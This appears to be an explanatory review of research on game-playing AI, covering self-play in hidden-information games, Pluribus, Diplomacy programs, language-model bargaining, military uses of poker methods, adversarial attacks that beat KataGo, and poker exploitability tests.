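Ataraxos's training is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, which researchers had long thought unsuitable for games with hidden information. According to MIT News, they assumed that algorithms built on game theory would clearly do better than general-purpose policy gradients. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, using five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. Each game has millions of decision points but is still small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

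In more than 7,000 training runs, none of the four specialized methods outperformed the generic ones. The specialized methods included DeepNash's algorithm and a neural-network version of CFR. The generic ones included PPO, a popular policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies had not tuned PPO well, partly because nobody expected it to work. PPO needs a stronger push towards randomness in hidden-information games than in the single-player problems researchers usually tune it for.

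Four of the Ataraxos researchers also worked on this study, so it is not independent support for their approach. The study leaves out programs that search during play, such as Libratus, so it doesn't show that a plain policy gradient would match them at poker.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play can approach a regularized equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that the best policy found during training gets close to the equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than the final policy getting close.

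Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, took the simple approach further. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a map and can see only the area around their own territory. The program used no search. It learned with PPO and a bonus for randomness, always played against its current self, and received a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it was first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test. It beat the two highest-rated people 189–67 and 32–18. Turns last half a second, which probably helps a program. Even so, the best people could still win often, and one of them won 36% of the games.

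The Generals.io results also suggest that the exact schedule for reducing the update size and the randomness bonus matters less than Ataraxos's designers thought. Straka and colleagues tried three schedules, and all three led to similar strength, though they ran each only once. The program seems to have learned its own form of belief about where the enemy base is. After first contact with the enemy but before the program found the base, one part of the network focused within one small block of the base's true position 79% of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess.

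Fan and Farina found a weakness in how PPO usually learns from such games. PPO needs an estimate of each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. In matching pennies at equilibrium, choosing heads has an advantage of zero. But the standard estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), uses the actions that follow in the sampled game, so it may return +1 when player 2 chooses heads and −1 when player 2 chooses tails. The estimates are right on average but very noisy, even if the value network is perfect. This noise fades in Go as the players settle on their best moves, but it remains in games with hidden information because good players keep choosing at random.

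Their solution is to average over everything the players might have done next, using a network that estimates the value of every action and is given the hidden information during training. This reduced exploitability by more than 15% in three test games and added about 5% to the computation. At no-limit hold'em, the resulting program beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 mbb/game over a million hands without search. Fan and Farina say this is not a decisive win. Poker's hidden hands are few enough for search to cover them all, and no one has yet shown that plain self-play can replace that search.

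Plain self-play can also fail when a program rarely wins by chance. Straka and colleagues had to start training with the two enemy bases close together, because a program playing at random almost never captured a distant one. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, studied the problem in versions of Kuhn poker where a player must move across a grid to make each bet. They started some training games partway through, from positions in synthetic data that stood in for records of skilled human play. This made much longer games solvable with the same computing power.

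In games with hidden information, however, these starting positions can teach the wrong strategy. If strong hands are more common in the recorded positions than in fresh deals, the program learns to fold too often. Lanier and colleagues greatly reduced this bias by telling the network whether each game began from a recorded position or a fresh deal, so it could learn a separate policy for each.

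## Do the methods work beyond two opposed players?

AlphaGo, Libratus and Ataraxos won games in which two players have exactly opposite interests. Self-play has also produced strong programs for games with more players or partly shared interests, but its guarantees don't hold in those games.

### What is special about two opposed players

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v, which is player 1's average result when both sides play perfectly. An equilibrium strategy earns player 1 at least v against any opponent, and player 2's equilibrium strategy holds player 1 to at most v.

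The players can therefore take their strategies from different equilibria. Suppose player 1 uses a strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 uses a strategy from another. Player 1's strategy guarantees player 1 at least v, and player 2's strategy holds player 1 to at most v. So player 1 earns exactly v, and the new pair is also an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. This is why Libratus could prepare alone, without knowing which equilibrium its opponents might choose.

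Both properties fail for two drivers who meet on a road. Each chooses a side, left or right from a bird's-eye view. If they pick different sides, they pass safely and gain a point each. If they pick the same side, they crash and lose a point each. In one equilibrium the first driver takes the left and the second takes the right, and in another they do the reverse. If each driver follows a different one of these, they crash, although both have chosen an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, both toss a coin. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of zero against anyone, but only because the drivers crash half of the time.

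Two programs that learn this game together will probably settle on one of the safe arrangements and score perfectly. Which one they settle on depends on chance events early in training. More computing power would not reveal which arrangement strangers use.

With three or more players, making the game zero-sum doesn't help. If a bank pays the drivers' winnings and collects their losses, the three results always sum to zero, but the drivers still have the same problem. An opponent can also change strategy in a way that hurts one player and helps another, so an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each choose an equilibrium independently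 will almost never end up evenly spaced.

Finding an equilibrium is also much harder with more than two players. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it, and the best complete method works only when each player has a handful of strategies. With CFR, each player still does about as well, on average, as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. CFR also still learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. But its average strategy isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

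### Pluribus: six-player poker

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. They aimed for it to beat elite professionals consistently, whether or not its strategy was an equilibrium.

Like Libratus, Pluribus has a blueprint, which it computed by playing against copies of itself with Monte Carlo CFR. Early in training it used a variant called Linear CFR, which weights the regrets from iteration T by T. After 1,000 iterations, the random play of the first iteration has about one part in 500,000 of the total weight, compared with one part in 1,000 in ordinary CFR.

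Pluribus follows the blueprint in most of the first betting round and searches after that. Solving to the end of the hand would take too long with six players, so it adapts the limited-depth search that Brown and colleagues had introduced for two. Where the search stops, it assumes that each player still in the hand chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand. The search starts with hand probabilities calculated from the strategy so far, which in two-player poker is called unsafe subgame solving.

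Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus's blueprint had taken millions of core hours. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors and needed about 20 seconds a hand.

Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats, each over 10,000 hands.

| Format | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | P value (one-tailed) |
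|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

In the first format, the players came from a pool of 13 professionals, including all four of Libratus's opponents. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against copies of Pluribus. The copies could not work together against them, because Pluribus does not identify its opponents or adapt to them.

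These results are good but less decisive than Libratus's. In the first format, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. Ferguson's loss of 25 mbb/game was small enough to be luck. The test relied on AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck. If hands varied as much as in the Libratus match, the standard error without AIVAT would have been about 140 mbb/game. Pluribus's win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days of the first test, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness, but no theorem rules one out.

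Pluribus shows that the methods can work without their guarantee. Poker may be an unusually easy case, though, because its players have few opportunities to cooperate. The developers of Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, suggest this as a reason why self-play was enough in poker.

### Diplomacy: when self-play learns the wrong customs

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and winning is almost impossible without such help. The game is zero-sum overall, but any two players may gain by working together against a third.

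In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, a program that plays Diplomacy without messages. Training followed AlphaZero's loop but used regret matching over the current turn's orders instead of tree search. In a two-player variant, DORA averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games. The researchers then trained it for the seven-player game and placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. A program as good as its opponents would score a seventh, or 14.3%.

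| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA from the first | 3.2% |

This is the drivers' problem on a larger scale. A support order works only if it matches the attack exactly, so allies need the same habits about who attacks and who supports. Each training run seems to have produced different habits, and even a program trained by the same method did badly among programs from a different run.

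The remedy was to tie the program to human behavior. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. Their planning method, piKL, then assumes that each player maximizes

u(π) − λ·KL(π, τ),

where u is the expected result of policy π and τ is the imitation policy. The KL penalty works as in Ataraxos's training, but it discourages straying from human play instead of random play. The number λ sets how strongly human habits count. The resulting probability of an action a is proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected result.

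Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the rarer order is worth 0.05 more. piKL gives the rarer order a probability of 15% when λ is 0.1 and 94% when λ is 0.01. The team's program, Diplodocus, uses a range of λ values to predict the other players, since some are more predictable than others, but uses a low λ to choose its own orders. It therefore predicts roughly human behavior and searches for a strong reply.

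Diplodocus used this method both in self-play and during games. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, its two versions ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, with standard errors of 4 points, so the tournament does not prove that they were better than the best humans.

### Cicero: adding conversation

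The full game also includes private negotiation, and nobody has to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero for this version. Its language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. Cicero repeats these steps whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. An imitation model predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
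2. piKL adjusts the predictions towards orders that would benefit the player. If someone promises to retreat but would gain by attacking, Cicero takes the promise less seriously.
3. Cicero picks its own best reply, with a small penalty for orders that its conversations make unlikely.
4. The language model writes a message that fits the orders planned for Cicero and the recipient, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would give away too much.

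The values in step 2 came from self-play without conversation. Simulating the messages would have taken too much computation, so the researchers relied on the fact that human players' moves already reflect their agreements.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was a program. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%, and the researchers compare this with its opponents' average of 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the six opponents in each game share the remaining 74.2%. An equal share for all seven players, 14.3%, is the fairer comparison.

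Cicero played at a strong human level, with no claim to be superhuman. Five-minute turns left little time for complicated bargaining. Cicero also planned its messages only around the current turn, without considering how they might affect its relationships with other players later. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 paper on testing language models in the game, cites an analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication.

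### Language models that bargain

Recent work starts from language models, which have already learned human language and many human customs. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained models to negotiate how to divide items, using the better games from self-play as training examples. Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play but only 2.5- to 6-fold with human partners, so much of the improvement did not carry over to people.

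Some kinds of training erase human customs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfishness benefits a player in the short run but leaves both players worse off if both choose it. When each model learned to maximize its own reward, every model they tried became greedy.

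They then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that makes a model reward good treatment and punish bad. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage to the model, A₁. Apart from discounting, the new method uses

A₁ + β·A₂·S,

where A₂ is the action's advantage to the other player, S is the sum of the model's own earlier advantages and β is a constant. Suppose that β is 1 and that cooperating costs the model 0.2 but gives the other player 0.6. If earlier rounds went well and S is 0.5, the total is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and training encourages cooperation. If S is −0.5, the total is −0.5, and training discourages it.

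Models trained this way earned more together and still resisted greedy opponents, including one that trained specifically against them. The method needs both players' rewards during training, which a company bargaining with a real rival would not have.

Training can also make a model a tougher bargainer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that learned from the economic outcome of two-party deals. It earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The reward measures how much one side takes from a deal, so this result is not evidence that both sides did better.

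People may also behave differently from the partners a model meets in training. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (*Cooperate to Compete*, 2026) had people and language models play a conquest game with private, non-binding deals. The people were significantly less reliable partners, and accepted 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models. Instructions based on such differences raised the models' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7% without further training. Ataraxos did not face this difficulty when it set record scores in the cooperative card game Hanabi, because its partners were copies of itself.

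### From poker to business and war

Sandholm has long argued that the poker methods are general. He told CBS News in *Can AI be trusted in warfare?* (2023) that almost all real-world problems involve hidden information and that his team's techniques were never just for poker. He has a financial interest in this being true. According to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, he founded two companies with exclusive licenses to his laboratory's technology: Strategic Machine, which covers poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot, which covers defense and intelligence. Brown also had a stake in both companies when the Pluribus paper appeared.

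The article names business fields where the methods could apply, but no customer or result. Brown and Sandholm note that people have applied equilibrium concepts to auctions, pricing and cybersecurity. This supports the usefulness of game theory, which is much older than Libratus, more than that of their algorithms.

The military work is better documented. In August 2018, Strategy Robot received a two-year Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. Sandholm told Wired that the technology could handle simulated decisions such as where to place military units. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a further $2.7 million from the Air Force Research Laboratory for work from December 2020 to August 2022. In the project summary, the company said it had worked on an Air Force planning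 problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018.

The total is uncertain. Sweetspot's directory entry *STRATEGY ROBOT INC* gives $9.0 million over four awards, but its amounts by agency add up to only $3.0 million. The missing $6 million could belong to the Army contract, though the entry does not explain the difference.

These records show that the Pentagon paid for research and that the company worked on planning problems, but not that commanders used the results or that the plans beat those of human staff. In 2023 Sandholm confirmed to CBS News that his company applied the principles to military strategy, operations and tactics, but he would not discuss particular uses. A U.S. Army statement that the Pluribus research is relevant to cybersecurity and defense expresses a hope for the technology and does not report its use.

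The Pentagon has also tried combining language models with simulations. It hired Scale AI to do this for Thunderforge, a planning system for commanders in Europe and the Indo-Pacific (Defense One, *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*, 2025).

### What a real conflict lacks

CFR has to calculate what would have happened after every action a player did not take. In poker, the rules define those outcomes exactly. Planners have no such rules for whether a damaged bridge will hold or a neighboring country will join a war, so they have to put their own guesses into the model.

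The payoffs are also uncertain. In Coin Toss, swapping the selling prices reversed the right way to guess. A negotiator or general who misjudges what the other side values can likewise choose the wrong strategy, and a better solver will not correct that mistake. The two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, either. Two companies can both gain from a deal, and two countries at war can both lose from escalation, so treating either case as zero-sum rules out some of the best outcomes.

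In poker, even an opponent's unexpected moves must be ones that the rules allow. When the professionals found bet sizes missing from Libratus's blueprint, the program could add them overnight because the rules define exactly what each bet does. A military model, by contrast, may not include a new weapon or an unexpected ally.

Self-play also needs a fast, accurate simulator. The one for Ataraxos performs millions of updates a second, and Sokota and colleagues claim practical use only for problems where people can build such a simulator. If the simulator is wrong, training may find a strategy that wins only because of the error. Similarly, when Ataraxos's search strayed too far from its network, it exploited quirks that real opponents did not share.

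The methods therefore best suit narrow military planning problems with two opposed sides, known equipment and a well-tested simulator. An undated call for military research listed by G2Xchange asks for almost exactly this: a program that uses self-play in detailed simulations to find approximate equilibria of zero-sum games. The main test is whether the program's plans can defeat experienced officers playing the enemy. Such officers could expose a weak strategy, but they cannot expose the simulator's errors about the real world if they play inside it.

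## Can a superhuman game program still be beaten?

KataGo has lost almost all its games against a program that amateurs can beat. The program is an *adversarial policy*, a player trained to beat a particular opponent by finding its mistakes. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, who trained the program, describe it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

### Training against a frozen opponent

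The researchers froze a copy of KataGo, which they call the victim, and had a new program, the adversary, play against it. The adversary began with random weights. It could run the victim's network on any position but could not see the victim's weights.

The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it didn't learn to imitate KataGo. Its search also took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network, whereas the search in ordinary self-play models the opponent as a copy of the program itself. The adversary could therefore find threats that KataGo would answer badly, which an ordinary search would discard because it would simulate good answers.

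A random player almost never beats KataGo, so the adversary started against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more. It could also learn from lost games because, like KataGo, it predicted who would own each point on the board.

### Passing too early

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network of the time, which was playing without search. Without search, that network is about as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of what it took to train KataGo.

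The adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. Human players would agree that such stones are doomed and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, stones count until someone captures them, and an empty area that touches both colors belongs to nobody. KataGo passed without capturing the stray stones, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary's corner worth more than KataGo's territory, which the stray stones had reduced.

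Many Go players would call this a technicality, and it was easy to fix. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

### The encircled group

They repeated the attack on the version with the passing rule, and the second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself.

A group of stones survives only while it has at least one empty point next to it, called a liberty. The adversary leaves a small group inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. In one game annotated on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary then spends more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a human player would find easily, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning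 at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often drops sharply just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for such a weak player. The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and giving it more did not help. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, roughly 14% of what KataGo's took.

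More search helps KataGo, but only slowly, because the search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network. The network misjudges all of those positions until the capture is close enough for the search to reach it.

Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network miscounts liberties. Each convolutional layer connects only neighboring points, so the network could count a long chain's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can go all the way round and include the same liberties again. The network might then count ten or fifteen liberties for a group that has five.

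The researchers found some support for the double-counting explanation. They compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that were identical except for one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity was similar through the early layers, then diverged sharply in a few places at layer 26. This shows where the problem arises but doesn't prove that double counting causes it.

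### An amateur beats the program that beats KataGo

Wang, a novice at Go, easily beat the adversary. Professionals would beat Wang, KataGo beats professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo. Such results are *non-transitive*, meaning that they form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no single ranking can describe them. Some researchers had argued that these circles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. The adversary wasn't trying to play well, so that may still be true among players who all are.

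Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player who loses to novices should never beat either program, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

People were better at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF, Leela Zero,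 Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

Whether KataGo still counts as superhuman depends on the opponent. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Gleave's team has settled on the term "typically superhuman".

### Why self-play missed it

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Suppose the figure is exactly one in 1,000, and that two copies of KataGo misplay such positions equally badly, so each wins half of those games. A new version that played these positions perfectly would win all of them, raising its overall score from 50% to 50.05%. That gain is about a third of an Elo point, far too small to show up in a test match between versions. But an adversary that can produce a ring in almost every game can use the same flaw to win almost every time.

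Fictitious play approaches an equilibrium only because each side finds the best possible reply to the other's past play. KataGo's training, by contrast, only searches for improvements among moves that its own network rates highly or that random noise brings in. Neither copy is likely to take 100 moves to build a trap that looks hopeless, so neither learns to avoid one. When a program beats all its earlier versions, this shows only that it has improved against players with much the same blind spots.

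### Three defences, and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings on the board. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network running 32 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks. It won 47% of its games against the May network when that network ran 4,096 simulations per move, again by capturing rings.

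In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The table shows how well new versions of the ring attack worked against each defence.

| Defence | KataGo-style victim's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
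| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on ring positions gave KataGo partial protection. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, one attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developers then added positions from that attack to the training, but Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that won most of its games against the next network.

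They also found an attack that does not use rings. KataGo makes a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently evaluating the position as if it could then recapture one. But the rules forbid the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, though it did worse than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless because the rule against repetition almost never matters there.

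The second defence had nine rounds. In each, the victim trained until it could handle the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could beat the new victim or ran out of computing time. With a modest amount of search, each victim could then win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. But every adversary found another kind of ring, with a different size, location or group inside it. A person would see these as minor variations on one trick, but the victim seems to have learned them one by one.

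A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate victims beat the final one 81% of the time at 512 simulations, after training with less than 5% of the victim's computing power. At 4,096 simulations, it won only 4% of the time. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover all the possible ones. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

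The third defence tested Wu's explanation. A vision transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly within one layer, so it relies less on passing a count from neighbor to neighbor. The researchers trained one from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 simulations per move, it reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it, and even the original adversary, trained only on KataGo, beat it 2.5% of the time at 512 simulations.

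Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. The rarity of rings in self-play is still a likely cause, because it would affect any kind of network.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers were still working on the problem in 2025. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training on blind spots and misjudged positions continued through that year, and neural networks in Go remain relatively weak at handling very large groups.

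In August 2026 the project began moving its self-play to transformers, which it found stronger and more efficient than its older networks. By September it reported in KataGo's training log that the new networks were healthy but probably not yet as strong as they should be. The strongest network on the project's site is now a transformer. The project bases its ratings on about two million games between KataGo networks, and warns that this may inflate them slightly. Because those games include only KataGo networks, the ratings don't measure how a network would do against a newly trained adversary, and no published attack on the new transformers shows this either. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the network will be a sufficient defense by itself.

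Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, thinks the best programs are still beatable. In a livestream reported in August 2026 by the Chinese outlet 三言财经, he said that people can win by pretending to be hopeless and playing chaotic moves until the program is worn down, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then. The report names no program or game, so it is weak evidence about the 2026 networks. His guess about AlphaGo is reasonable, given how many similar programs share the flaw, but outsiders can't test it because DeepMind never released the program. Shin Jin-seo used a very different method to beat KataGo in July 2026, protecting a two-stone head start with sound play.

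### Has anyone looked for such holes in poker programs?

The theorem behind Libratus's subgame solver limits how much errors in the solver's estimates can add to the program's exploitability, but nobody has measured the whole program's exploitability. Computing the best possible reply to a no-limit strategy is infeasible, so *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test that needs less computation, called local best response, which DeepStack's developers also used. The tester knows how the program would play every possible hand and uses this to update the probability of each hand after each of the program's actions. If the program would bet with every pair of aces but with only a tenth of its weak hands, a bet makes aces ten times as likely relative to weak hands as before.

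The tester then picks the action with the highest expected gain, assuming that nobody will bet again after the program's reply. For a bet of size a when there is nothing to call, the gain compared with folding is

f · pot + (1 − f) · [w · (pot + a) − (1 − w) · a],

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the tester's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is $400, the tester bets $400, the program folds half of the time, and the tester beats 30% of the hands that call. The bet is worth 200 + 0.5 × (240 − 280) = $180. If the tester would win 40% of the time by checking to the end, checking is worth $160, so the tester bets.

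This way of playing is crude but legal, so the best possible opponent would win at least as much on average. The table gives the tester's winnings in mbb/game against four programs from the annual competition and an experimental one that kept every hand separate but was built with only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 mbb/game.

| Program | Tester only folds or calls | Tester may also bet the pot or all-in | Tester has 56 bet sizes |
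|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Experimental program | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

In the last two columns, the tester only checked or called in the first two betting rounds. It did far better that way, because otherwise it made big bets too early.

Matches between the top programs had not revealed losses this large. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, yet the tester won more from Slumbot than from Act1, so a better match result did not mean a strategy was harder to exploit. The tester won thousands with bets that the programs' abstractions almost always included, so most of the losses came from grouping similar cards. The experimental program avoided this weakness but could not defend against unfamiliar bets.

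The last row also shows that the test can miss a weakness. With the pot and all-in as the only bets, the tester lost 536 mbb/game to the experimental program, although an ideal opponent limited to the same bets would have won 90 mbb/game. Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack beat the tester by more than 350 mbb/game, which was encouraging but did not prove that DeepStack was hard to exploit.

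There is no published result for Libratus, but it would probably have done much better than the older programs, because its subgame solver avoided both weaknesses in the last two rounds, where the tester won most of its money. *Approximate exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2020) classes DeepStack and Libratus as strong because they beat professionals and have theoretical guarantees, which is reasonable but indirect evidence. Timbers and colleagues proposed replacing the hand-written tester with one that learns and searches, much like the Go adversary. This learned tester beat a copy of AlphaZero at Go in 65% of games at 800 simulations per move. Nobody has reported a comparable attack on Libratus.

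### Does it matter that the opponent couldn't change?

One objection to the Go results is that the contest was unfair. The adversary had unlimited access to a frozen copy of KataGo's network for thousands of GPU-days. No human champion has ever faced an opponent who could practice against a perfect copy of the champion's brain, and such an opponent might find weaknesses in people too. Go players had used KataGo heavily for years without discovering the ring attack, which suggests that ordinary play was unlikely to reveal it.

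This is a good argument about the effort needed to find a weakness, but using one takes much less. Pelrine needed only the adversary's game records to beat a bot whose network he could not query, and he also beat programs that the adversary had never trained against. Frozen opponents are also common in practice. Anyone can download KataGo's networks for free, and a downloaded network doesn't learn from its losses, so the same trick keeps working on it.

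A human who lost a ring this way would know to watch for it after one game, and Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can easily learn the defence. KataGo needed new training, and even then it learned to handle particular rings better than rings in general. Libratus did change during its match, because it was repaired overnight. The professionals had only 20 days against a changing opponent, so their failure to find a lasting weakness is much weaker evidence that none existed than if a program had attacked a fixed copy for months and failed.

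## Where has AlphaGo's approach worked outside games?

DeepMind has used the training loop and tree search of AlphaGo's successors to find faster algorithms, compress video and prove theorems. These problems resemble Go in ways that help a program learn. The program can work out the exact result of a move with little computation, and each attempt ends in a clear score. A failed attempt uses up only computing time, so the program can practise as much as its hardware permits. None of the problems has an opponent, so the researchers framed each one as a single-player game.

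| System | State | Move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | What remains of a matrix multiplication | One multiplication of two numbers | −1 per move, with a penalty for not finishing |
| AlphaDev | The program so far and its effect on memory | One processor instruction | Correct output and speed |
| MuZero for video | Data about the video and the bits used so far | How heavily to compress the next frame | +1 or −1 against its own past results |
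| AlphaProof | Known facts and goals still to prove | One step of a proof | −1 per step |

### Faster algorithms

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices, so using his method at both levels multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

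*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a program built to look for more shortcuts of this kind. A three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, records which products belong in which entries of the answer. Each move specifies which entries of the two matrices to combine before multiplying, and where to use the product. The program subtracts each move's contribution from the tensor and finishes when only zeros remain. The list of moves is then a correct algorithm and needs no separate proof.

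Most versions of this game have more than 10^12 possible moves per turn, so the search considers only a sample that the network proposes. Breaking a tensor into a short list of moves is hard, but the researchers could make as many solved examples as they wanted by building tensors from random lists of moves. Training on both these examples and the program's own games worked much better than training on either alone.

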